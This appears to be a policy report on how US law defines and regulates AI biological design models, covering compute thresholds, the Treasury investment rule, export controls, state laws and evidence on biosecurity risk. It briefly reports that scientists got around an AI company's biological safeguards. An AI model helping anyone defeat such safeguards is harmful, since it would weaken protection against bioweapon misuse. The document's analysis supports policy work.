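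| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Disclose training data, abilities, tests and known risks under Federal Trade Commission rules | In the House, with no markup by August 2026 | Depends on whether a model for one field counts as a foundation model |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | AI developers and companies that deploy AI | Take care to prevent foreseeable harm, or face liability | Not formally introduced by August 2026 | Possibly, since the duty concerns AI systems in general |
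| S. 3952 | NIST | Develop standards and evaluation tools; no developer duty in the research service's description | Introduced, not enacted | No |
| Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) | Federal agencies | Assess risks and recommend legal changes | In the Senate, with no markup by August 2026 | No |
| AI public health strategy bill (S. 501) | Department of Health and Human Services | Write a strategy for AI-related health threats | In the Senate, with no markup by August 2026 | No |
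| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) | Department of Homeland Security | Assess each year how terrorists might use generative AI, including for biological weapons | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | No |

According to the Belfer list compiled by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, none of the current Congress's bills with safety duties for frontier developers had reached markup by August 2026. Markup is the committee meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. The AI bills on the list that advanced dealt with sexual deepfakes. In the previous Congress, a bill by Senator John Thune to require risk assessments for the most consequential AI systems got through markup but never received a floor vote. Romney left the Senate two weeks after introducing his bill, and the list shows no successor to it.

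The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act of 2023 would have helped fill the largest gap in the Belfer proposal by having federal health officials identify the capabilities at which AI becomes useful for biological misuse. Congress did not pass the bill, and nobody has reintroduced it in the current Congress. A regulator would now have to work out those thresholds while also writing the rules.

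### Objections and replies

#### Cost to academic laboratories

A university group with a few researchers and no lawyers might give up on useful work if it had to test each model, document the results and wait for a regulator. Anthropic avoids this problem with its revenue and spending test, which leaves universities out. Romney's bill states that new rules should not keep newcomers out of the industry, and its high compute threshold has the same effect for now.

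Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation costs money but deny that policymakers must choose between safety and innovation. They point to case studies of AI-enabled biology in which well-designed safeguards also helped research, for example by making data easier to trace. These cases show that the benefits of some safeguards offset their cost, but those of a compulsory test before release might not. The group's proposals for practical support are more convincing, especially the shared federal platform, tax credits and access to government testing facilities.

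The cost would depend mostly on the compute threshold. Testing all the biological models in Epoch AI's survey would not be worth the time. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover only ESM3, Evo 2 and perhaps a few others, whose developers could already afford very large training runs. The penalty would also need to change. If Congress simply added biological models to the Hawley bill, the bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would apply to a nonprofit as well as to Google. Fines that grow with revenue, as Anthropic proposes, would be fairer.

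#### Models that anyone can download

Duties that apply after release, including the power Anthropic has proposed for restricting models already in use, would achieve very little once a developer has published a model's weights. The Hawley and Romney bills both count open release as deployment, so any duty that developers must meet before deployment would apply to open models too.

The Belfer group wants developers of the most advanced biological design tools to write a risk assessment before they publish weights or allow unrestricted further training. Under this proposal, the developers of the first Evo model would have had to consider in advance that others might train it on the viruses they had left out. It is not entirely clear whether the proposal would be binding, since the group asks for "federal guidance" in one sentence and "mandatory" standards in the next.

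A foreign developer could still publish a similar model, and Americans could download it. The Romney bill would define covered models by whether people in the United States can use them, but an American agency would struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory in China. Rules for domestic developers would reduce the number of dangerous open models without eliminating them. The rules would also hinder American science somewhat, because open models let researchers check each other's work and adapt the models to new diseases.

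#### Dangerous models that need little compute

Any compute threshold would miss a small model trained on dangerous viruses, unless Congress set it so low that it also covered hundreds of harmless tools.

The bills would be hard to update. The Energy Department could propose a new definition under the Hawley bill, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Romney's bill would have the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. The annual agency review that Anthropic suggests, with input from companies and outside experts, would probably be faster.

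Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would regulate by capability, which addresses the problem directly. But a developer cannot know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it, so a duty to test that applies only above the threshold would be circular. The regulator would need a simpler way to decide which models should be tested.

Training data could provide that sign, because developers generally know what data they used. The Belfer group cites research suggesting that data on viruses and other pathogens that infect humans significantly improves a model's ability to design dangerous ones. Congress could require a basic test of any model trained on more than a set amount of such data, whatever its size, and impose the heavier duties only on models that scored well. That would exempt most academic models but cover a small specialist model that a threshold of 10^26,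 or even 10^23, would miss. Vaccine researchers would bear much of the burden, since they need the same data.

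## Does any binding definition of a regulated biological model survive?

The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress has given no agency broad power over AI in biology. It also found that the country has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls certain dangerous microbes and toxins but not model weights.

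The Treasury Department, however, has defined biological models for a limited purpose, using powers it got for other reasons. Since 2 January 2025, its regulations have barred Americans from investing in certain Chinese developers of large biological models. The definition uses nearly the same words as Biden's revoked order on AI, but its computing threshold is ten times higher.

### The definition in the investment rule

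The Treasury's rule comes from Executive Order 14105, which Biden signed in August 2023, less than three months before the AI order. The earlier order declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and China was the only such country it named. Biden worried that American investors give Chinese companies management help, contacts and a good name that attracts other investors, as well as money.

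Trump revoked the AI order but kept this one. The rule that carries it out is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), usually called Part 850 after its place in the federal code. It treats an investment in a Chinese AI developer in one of these ways:

- The investment is prohibited if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or with more than 10^24 operations "using primarily biological sequence data".
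- It is also prohibited, whatever the amount of computation, if the system is meant for military use or mass surveillance. Military use includes designing biological weapons.
- The investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury if the system took more than 10^23 operations to train, whatever the data, or if the company intends it for certain uses such as controlling robots.

The ban on investing in developers of biological models probably covered no publicly known Chinese model when the Treasury issued it. The largest candidate, BioMap's xTrimoPGLM-100B, was above the threshold in Biden's AI order but below the Treasury's threshold for the ban. An American who bought a stake in BioMap would have had to report the deal because of that model, but the model alone would not have made the deal illegal.

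The Treasury's biological threshold is only ten times lower than its general one, compared with a thousand times in Biden's AI order, so the word "primarily" matters less. Epoch AI gave the example of a general model that could learn every known protein sequence without a report under the AI order. If a Chinese company built that model with 10^25 operations, an American investor would at least have to notify the Treasury. Above 10^25 operations, the investment would be illegal. The share of biological data matters only between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, where it determines whether the investment is banned or only has to be reported.

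The definitions section of the Treasury's rule has 29 entries, but none for "biological sequence data" or "primarily." Evo 2 is an easy case because its developers trained it on DNA. ESM3 is harder because its training data included the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences. A model trained mainly on three-dimensional structures might not meet the definition, even if it were just as good at designing proteins.

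#### Who has to obey it

The rule binds "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and anyone in the United States. They must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making prohibited investments. The company that receives the investment has no duties under the rule.

A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, legal home or main place of business is in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if people and companies from those places own at least half of it. A holding company elsewhere can also be covered. A Cayman Islands company, for example, would be off limits if it held shares in a Chinese developer of large biological models and earned most of its revenue through that developer.

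Investors break the rule only if they knew the relevant facts or could have discovered them through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury considers what they asked the company, what assurances they sought in the contract, and whether they checked public and commercial databases. It treats evasive answers as a warning sign. An investor in a Chinese protein-design company therefore has to find out how much computation and what data the company used to train its models. If the company will not say, the investor can often estimate the computation from a model's size and the amount of training data, as Epoch AI does.

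American developers can train a biological model of any size in the United States without breaking this rule, but it could affect their work with Chinese partners. The rule would prohibit the Arc Institute, for example, from forming a joint venture with a Beijing company to train a larger successor to Evo 2, even if the venture were based in Singapore. It would also stop an American company from opening a subsidiary in Shanghai to train such a model.

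#### Which money it covers

The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that give the lender rights like those of an owner, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds. It exempts publicly traded shares and passive stakes of up to $2 million in a fund. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers to be in the national interest.

The list of covered transactions does not include gifts. An American foundation could apparently give a Chinese university money to train a model larger than Evo 2, even though an American venture fund could not buy shares in a company doing the same work. Sanctions or other laws might still stop the foundation. The July 2026 research policy already bars federal money from life-science research in countries of concern.

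This gap fits the rule's purpose. The Treasury wanted to keep China from gaining the know-how that comes with investment, and a donor supplies less of it than an investor with a board seat. The rule was not meant as a general safeguard against dangerous biological models, which would have little reason to treat gifts and investments differently.

#### Penalties and enforcement

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, sets the penalties. The largest civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Treasury can force investors to sell what they bought and can refer willful violations to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution.

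The first civil penalty came in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026), an American company paid $200,000 for failing to report that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in a Chinese robotics and AI company. The case did not involve biology, but it shows that the Treasury enforces even the notification duty, including for small investments.

The Treasury expected the rule to produce about 318 notifications a year, but National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) puts the total at roughly 100 in the first 21 months. Americans may be investing less in Chinese technology than officials assumed, or some may not be reporting their investments. The Treasury generally has to keep the notifications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned a biological model.

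### Congress kept the program, and the Treasury may drop the definition

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, when Congress passed an earlier law on foreign investment, it weakened or removed provisions to control outbound investment, partly because companies objected. Congress returned to the subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 and contains the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act.

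The COINS Act gives the Treasury's program a basis in statute, so it no longer depends only on a national emergency that the president must renew each year. The program is now part of the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand reports from AI developers. The COINS Act also extends the program to countries such as Russia and Iran, and to technologies such as hypersonic weapons. It leaves most technical limits to the Treasury, so the biological threshold is still set by the Treasury's regulation.

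Congress, however, directed the Treasury to "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the requirements of the old regulation, Part 850, as necessary, in a clause quoted in Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). The deadline for new regulations is 13 March 2027. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that the Treasury has told investors to remain "in full compliance" with the current ones in the meantime. In November 2026 Holland & Knight still gave 10^24 operations as the threshold for systems trained mainly on biological sequences.

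#### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed the new regulations, which would abolish every compute threshold for AI, including the biological one. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make covered investments in a Chinese developer of any AI system. The proposal calls these systems "super intelligence" because Trump ordered agencies in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", but it would apply to a simple image classifier as well as to a frontier model.

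The Treasury's reason is that no single measure separates advanced models from the rest. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* reports the Treasury's argument that developers now improve their models in other ways, such as training them on synthetic data or refining them after the main training run. This weakness of compute thresholds would also affect a domestic rule for biological models. The Treasury can easily avoid the problem because it is willing to cut off investment in the whole Chinese AI industry, but a regulator of American developers could not do the same.

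The proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, a field the COINS Act does not name. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make products such as medicines, certain toxins or biofuels. It would also cover laboratory automation, gene sequencing and "certain computational or bioinformatics tools", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). A protein-design model could plausibly be such a tool. If so, investors would have two reasons to avoid a Chinese company that developed one, and neither would depend on the amount of computation used.

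Lawyers disagree about whether Part 850 would survive the new regulations. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) says the new regulations would be a separate part of the code alongside it, while National Law Review's article on the revised rule says they would replace it. The practical difference may be small, because deals that close before the new regulations take effect would stay under the current ones. The 10^24 definition could therefore remain in the code for old investments and have no effect on new ones.

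The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and could still change the proposal. The proposal would ban investment in every AI developer, which Congress does not require, and National Law Review expects strong objections to this. The Treasury accepts that the biotechnology ban could harm public health, and has asked whether to limit the part on medicines to the most advanced technologies. A pending bill in Congress would also let the Treasury review licensing deals with Chinese drug companies, which the proposal does not cover.

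If the proposal becomes final unchanged, American investors will face stricter limits on Chinese biological models than they do now. But the only compute threshold still in force that was written for biological models will no longer apply to new deals.

### Export controls

Unlike an investment rule, which controls what Americans put into a foreign company, export controls restrict what they send abroad. Most export controls are enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was also supposed to run the reporting scheme under Biden's AI order.

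The bureau came close to controlling models directly in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly covered computer chips, but it also created a control on the weights of AI models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*, the control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. The bureau cited the development of weapons of mass destruction among its concerns, but it did not follow the Treasury, which had set a lower threshold for biological models two months earlier.

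This control would not have covered Evo 2, because the model used far too little computation and the Arc Institute publishes its weights. Since open models were exempt, a developer could avoid the license requirement by publishing a model's weights.

The control on weights never had any effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce said that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and later replace it. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), the bureau also issued guidance that day warning that some AI-related deals with Chinese companies might need a license. The announcement alone did not remove the rule from the federal code, but this makes no difference for biological models, since none is known to have come near the threshold of 10^26 operations.

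Older export controls might apply to biological software, but they fit AI models badly. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 American policies that might affect AI for protein design. One was the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of goods, software and technology that may need an export license. They concluded that the list does not clearly cover model weights or general protein-design software. Their paper is weak evidence because they wrote it at a hackathon and no lawyer checked their reading of the policies.

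The list itself mostly supports them. In 2021 Commerce added a control on software for certain DNA synthesis machines, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. Evo 2 can design sequences, but its developers did not make it to run such a machine. Export rules also forbid Americans to supply controlled goods or software that they know someone will use to make biological weapons. That rule applies to any kind of software, but only when the supplier knows of the weapons purpose, and the export rules generally do not cover software published for everyone.

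The rule could therefore cover a closed biological model if its developer sold it to a buyer with a known weapons program. The rule would apply because of the buyer's purpose, and it would apply equally to a small statistical program sold for the same purpose.

Manlangit and colleagues also concluded that neither the United States nor Britain has a binding rule that specifically addresses AI for protein engineering. They do not discuss a partial exception, the Treasury's investment rule, which singles out models trained on biological sequences and under which investors can be fined for violations. But they are right that no instrument they reviewed imposes an enforceable duty when a model produces a design, before anyone orders DNA or begins an experiment.

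### State laws

The best-known state law on advanced AI is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

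SB 53 treats biology as a type of harm. Companies must plan for catastrophic risks, including a frontier model giving expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. A company must therefore consider what its chatbot could tell a would-be attacker about viruses, but building a model that handles only DNA does not by itself make a developer subject to the law. Manlangit and colleagues write that the law is not specific to biosecurity and does not directly address protein-design models.

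A biological model could come under SB 53 in one way, because the law counts the computation used for a model's original training together with any the developer adds later. If a large AI company took a chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trained it further on millions of genomes, the result would still be a frontier model. A university that trained a separate model on the same genomes would probably use a tiny fraction of the computation and have no duties under the law, even though the two models might be equally good at designing viruses.

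New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois's SB 315 is another frontier AI measure. Any state law with a 10^26 threshold would exclude Evo 2 for the same reason SB 53 does. A state could set a lower threshold for biological models, as the Treasury did, but neither California nor New York has done so in these laws.

### Evo 2 and a Chinese copy

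Evo 2 shows how little these rules overlap. Its training took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the revoked threshold of 10^23 and the Treasury's threshold of 10^24 for biological models, but is below the Treasury's general threshold of 10^25 and well below 10^26.

Suppose a private company in Shanghai trains an identical model on the same data, and a California venture fund wants to buy a tenth of the company for $20 million. The fund is a U.S. person, the company is Chinese, the model took more than 10^24 operations to train, and all its training data is DNA. The investment is therefore prohibited unless the fund can show that it made a reasonable inquiry and had no way of knowing these facts. If the fund invested anyway, it could face a civil penalty of up to $40 million and an order to sell its shares.

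If the company had stopped training at 9 × 10^23 operations, the fund could have invested as long as it filed a notification. If the company were publicly traded, the fund could usually buy its shares without filing one. The rule would not apply if the fund invested the same $20 million in a Boston company with the same model.

The case is harder if the Shanghai company instead downloads Evo 2, which is free, trains it further on a modest budget and sells the result to drug companies. The Treasury's rule counts "substantive modification" as developing an AI system, and its exception for adapting someone else's model covers only internal, noncommercial use. The company would therefore probably count as the developer of a system above the threshold, even though Americans had paid for nearly all the computation. If so, its investors would face a ban, although the Arc Institute may legally give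 Evo 2 to anyone in the world.

The table compares the main instruments. Its last column assumes that an American fund buys a private stake in the Shanghai company.

| Instrument | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Evo 2, trained in the United States | The same model, trained in China with American investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's AI order | Models trained mainly on biological sequences, above 10^23 | Revoked January 2025 | Above the threshold, but the duty no longer exists | Probably never covered, because the developer is foreign |
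| Treasury investment rule (Part 850) | Chinese developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences, above 10^24 | In force | No | Yes, the investment is prohibited |
| Treasury's proposed replacement | Developers of any AI system in China and other listed countries | Open for comment until 7 December | No | Yes, at any amount of computation |
| AI Diffusion Rule, control on weights | Closed models above 10^26 | Commerce has said it will not enforce it | No | No |
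| Commerce Control List | Listed goods, software and technology | In force | Not clearly, and published weights are generally exempt | Not clearly |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Certain dangerous microbes and toxins | In force | No | No |
| July 2026 research policy | Federally funded life-science research | In force | No, unless an entity of concern takes part | Bars federal money but not private investment |
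| California's SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10^26 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models above 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No |

Other laws could still make the Chinese model harder to build. For instance, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a model of this size needs many of them. But those restrictions depend on the chips and the buyer, so they would slow a Chinese chatbot of the same size just as much.

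### A definition for investors, but no duty for developers

A binding definition of a regulated biological model survives in a regulation that is still in force. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations using mainly biological sequence data, and the Treasury can fine an investor who ignores it. The regulation prohibits investments rather than models, but an investor still has to decide whether a particular biological model meets the definition, because the legality of the deal can depend on the answer.

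No federal law requires an American developer to report, test or secure a biological model because it meets this definition or any other. The Arc Institute could use its own money and computers to train a model a hundred times larger than Evo 2 on the genomes of human viruses, and the Treasury's rule would not apply. Training a model that size would take more than 10^26 operations, so California's law might apply if the state considered a DNA model general enough to be a foundation model. Even then, the institute's revenue would be too low for the law's heaviest duties to apply.

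Congress or Commerce could borrow the Treasury's wording for a domestic rule, much as the Treasury borrowed from Biden's AI order. They would first have to decide what counts as biological sequence data and how much of it makes a model "primarily" biological. American investors have been able to leave these questions unanswered because few Chinese models come near the threshold. ESM3's developers would face them immediately under a domestic rule with the same threshold.

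## How much risk do specialised biological models add?

The four views of US policy depend partly on how dangerous people think these models are. Leaving the models alone makes most sense if a design is nearly harmless until someone builds it and building it stays difficult. Legally requiring tests makes most sense if the models can already help an attacker do something that older methods can't.

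Arguments about the risk from specialised biological models often mix in evidence on chatbots. More than 50 experts, including congressional staff and officials from the biotechnology commission, discussed these risks in Washington in June 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several of them thought that language models lower the barriers for a wider range of people. Others focused on biological design tools, which may extend what skilled people can do. So the main question for a specialised model is how much more a skilled person could do with it than without it.

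### The study that the order commissioned

Trump had already revoked Biden's order when the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the study that the order had called for. Fuller (2025) announced the result that March in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is based on a committee's reading of the scientific literature and three public meetings with experts between August and October 2024. The committee saw no classified information and did not try to assess who might want to attack. It excluded general chatbots but included language models trained further on biological data. Most earlier studies had looked at chatbots, so the committee had what it called a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological tools.

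The committee considered three tasks, from the simplest to the most complex:

- **Designing a toxin or another single molecule.** Existing tools could do this, and could redesign known toxins. The harm would probably be local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few specific features connected with disease, but poor data and the complexity of living things limited them.
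- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The tools did best where they had the best data. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape directly, and AlphaFold had about 200,000 such measurements to learn from. But how easily a virus spreads depends on many of its parts, on the person it infects and on how it evolves. Scientists shared more than 15 million coronavirus genomes during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, but have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them.

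The National Academies' most persuasive example comes from gene therapy. To carry treatments into a patient's cells, doctors use certain viruses that cannot reproduce, and researchers have unusually good data on which cells these viruses enter. Even so, when researchers want one of these viruses to enter a different type of cell, AI can only suggest a large batch of candidates, which they narrow down through repeated rounds of testing. An attacker with worse data would probably need even more trial and error.

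The committee was assessing how much risk AI adds, so it also pointed out that scientists can predict some traits of pathogens without AI. A model that predicts those traits no better than the other methods adds little risk, even if its output looks alarming.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of a compute threshold. The Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would watch for certain datasets and abilities and investigate when one appeared. For example, if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (one that can reproduce), officials would assess whether it could help someone make a weapon. The committee expected new data to give the earliest warning, since a model cannot learn what nobody has measured. The strategy fits CAISI's testing role better than it fits the 2023 order, which set a compute threshold.

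### What later work changed

The committee's judgment about viruses soon needed qualifying. In the experiment described earlier, scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 they built worked. According to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, the designers had trained the model further on related viruses, then used prompts and filters suited to the virus they wanted. Some would call the results new versions of a known virus rather than viruses designed from scratch.

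On either description, the unqualified claim that no tool can design a virus is out of date. But the committee's formal conclusion was only that AI tools could not design and build transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential", and a virus that infects only bacteria does not contradict that.

It is harder to say whether the experiment meets the committee's condition for an investigation. About one design in 18 worked, so success is hardly predictable for any single design, but a laboratory that builds a few hundred can reasonably expect some to work. Meeting the condition would only require officials to assess the risk, so it seems sensible to treat the condition as met.

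Other results support the committee's caution. Teran reports that on EVEREST, a test of how well models predict the effects of mutations in viruses, small purpose-built tools generally beat large models such as Evo 2. That comparison favors the small tools, because Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, and the testers did not train it further on viral data. But large DNA models also lost to specialized ones in a November 2025 comparison of how well they predict gene activity, which did not involve dangerous viruses, as Teran reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (spring 2026).

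Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Boltz-1, an open model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 and performed comparably using a quarter of the training compute. A threshold set just below AlphaFold 3's training compute would not have covered Boltz-1.

NTI, which publishes the two scans, consults roughly 10 to 20 experts for each and has a working group review the drafts. The 21 people interviewed for the winter edition disagreed about DNA models like Evo; some considered them revolutionary and others found them disappointing. By spring, the experts described progress in protein and DNA models as continued refinement, with no fundamental shift. These are informed opinions, and a different group of experts might have been more or less worried.

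The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) takes the much stronger position that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". Both descriptions could be true, since a large change can happen in small steps. But the passage combines advice from chatbots with designs from biological models. It also describes design tools as able to predict how genetic changes affect an organism, which models have repeatedly done poorly in tests on viruses.

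### Surveys of models and safeguards

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to work out which biological tools deserve the most attention. They found 1,131 tools through scientific papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches, judged that 367 might be among the most advanced, and fully assessed 57 of those. In rating each tool, they considered how useful its abilities could be for misuse, how mature it was and how available it was.

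RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Over 60 percent of the red tools (at least eight) were open source.

The researchers picked the 57 tools from the advanced end of the field and wanted a variety of tasks, so the finding that nearly a quarter were rated red can't be extended to all 1,131. A red rating also does not show that anyone could make a weapon with the tool. Zakaria treats it as a reason for urgent hands-on testing, which supporters of federal testing also want. The tools came from 76 countries, so American rules would cover only some of their developers.

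Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a larger follow-up to its survey of 370 models, examined what developers do to prevent misuse. Researchers used language models to filter about 34,000 papers and extract details of 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard. Developers reported a risk assessment before release for 2.5 percent and a test for dangerous abilities for 2.3 percent.

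Even those figures overstate how many specialized models have safeguards, because the survey includes leading chatbots. Of the chatbots, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent (about 17) of the other models. Most of those 17 relied on safety measures added after the main training, and about six had filtered their training data.

The survey relies on published papers, so it provides little information about models that drug companies keep private. Epoch AI also did not judge whether the safeguards work. The two surveys could be combined to check how many of RAND's 13 red tools have safeguards, which would be more useful to Congress than an average over a thousand mostly harmless models. Epoch AI shares its safeguard data only with people who have a legitimate interest, so the comparison might have to stay private.

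Epoch AI's researchers think the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than computation does, and that computation may matter even less for misuse. Among the 1,009 models with known training data, 38 used GISAID, a shared collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. If Congress wrote a rule based on training with data from human viruses, it might therefore cover a few dozen recent models, though some models will have used other virus collections.

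### What the novice trial measured

The best-known experiment on AI and biological risk tested language models. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. Only 5.2 percent of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, credits a trial of this kind to the research groups Active Site and METR.

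Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference, even a doubling of the success rate. It is still useful evidence against the idea that a chatbot quickly turns a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already outperformed human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks expert-level questions in writing, but answering questions about a procedure is evidently different from carrying it out.

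The trial provides almost no evidence about specialized models, because its participants were beginners doing practical work, and a design model would mostly help a trained biologist decide what to make. It is also weak evidence about current chatbots, because it used models from mid-2025. Teran reports that in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each assessed their own new model and rated it as a meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not equal to an expert's help with a new catastrophic weapon.

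#### When a chatbot runs the biological model

The distinction between language models and specialised biological models is getting harder to maintain. Users of a protein model once had to know which one to choose, how to install it and what its output meant. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with other software, can increasingly handle these steps for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists, was released in April 2026 with connections to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

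Neither the National Academies study nor the novice trial measured how much this wider access adds to the risk. The Belfer Center, which wants legal duties for specialized models, calls lower barriers the most immediate risk and attributes them to language models and open biological tools together.

The chatbot's safeguards might stop a dangerous request before it reaches the biological model, which probably has none. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those people were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. Some of the experts Teran interviewed complained that such safeguards often block legitimate research.

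### Do the designs work?

Skeptics argue that a model can design impressive sequences that do nothing in a laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of their argument, someone has to make and test a design before anyone knows whether it has practical value. The design "may not be viable", and it may be harmless even if the model predicts that it is dangerous.

That is true of any single design, but published experiments show that a fair number do work. Early in 2026, researchers reported AI-designed proteins that bind to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. Designed enzymes have been less successful. Those from models that take instructions in plain English don't always function, and they often work less well than natural enzymes. Most designs for viruses that infect bacteria failed. On this evidence, the skeptics are largely wrong about single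 proteins but have a much better case about whole viruses, which is roughly the distinction the National Academies committee made.

Failures matter most to someone who can make only a few attempts. If a model's success rate rose from one design in 18 to one in two, a person with three attempts would go from probably failing to probably succeeding. The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest for attackers with few resources, but better models would also weaken it most for them.

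A dangerous virus is also much harder to test than one that infects bacteria. Scientists can see in a dish whether a virus kills bacteria, but they can't find out that way whether a virus would spread through a city. An attacker would have to trust the model's prediction or run a large and risky research program, which favors states over individuals.

Automated laboratories could make it cheaper to test many designs. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments, using the results of earlier rounds to plan later ones. But the experts in the spring scan said that most such laboratories can automate only particular procedures and are less flexible than a human researcher. The National Academies committee listed better automated laboratories among the developments to monitor, along with designs that need little testing.

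### What would change each side's mind

Several experts told Teran that researchers keep producing evaluations although nobody has decided what result would be unacceptable. The people debating policy haven't decided this either, but the arguments on each side suggest what should count as unacceptable.

The most useful missing experiment is probably a trial in which trained biologists try to design something harmless, some using a specialized model and others the best older methods. If those with the model succeeded far more often, or needed far fewer attempts, skeptics would have to accept that these models add a real ability, though they could still question whether it extends to dangerous viruses. If the two groups did equally well, Congress would have much less reason to put duties on the developers of such models. No such trial appears to have been published, and *We need more empirical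 research on biological AI model safety* says that basic measurements of biological models are still missing.

The case for a compute threshold also depends on whether large models overtake small ones on viruses after further training on the right data. Government scientists could test this in a secure setting. If the large models still did worse, a threshold based on computation would be hard to defend, and the case for one based on training data or tested abilities would be stronger.

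The administration's position depends more on laboratories than on models. Evidence that an untrained person could send a design to an automated laboratory and get back a working organism would undermine it, because controls on experiments rely on a scientist or a university committee to notice dangerous work. The biotechnology commission's case for access tiers would be stronger if a new public dataset suddenly made models much better at predicting how viruses cause disease.

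Officials might be unable to publish the details of any of these results. The experts at the June 2025 meeting suggested releasing the general findings to the public and sending sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. Congress would need at least the general findings to use the results in deciding whether to impose a new duty.

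## Can screening of DNA orders replace rules on models?

If DNA suppliers reliably caught dangerous orders, Congress would have less need to know what every biological AI model can do. The Trump administration is relying on such screening, and on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will make suppliers' checks stricter for federally funded research. But the policy covers only part of the market, and even perfect screening would not reveal who is training which models.

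### How screening works

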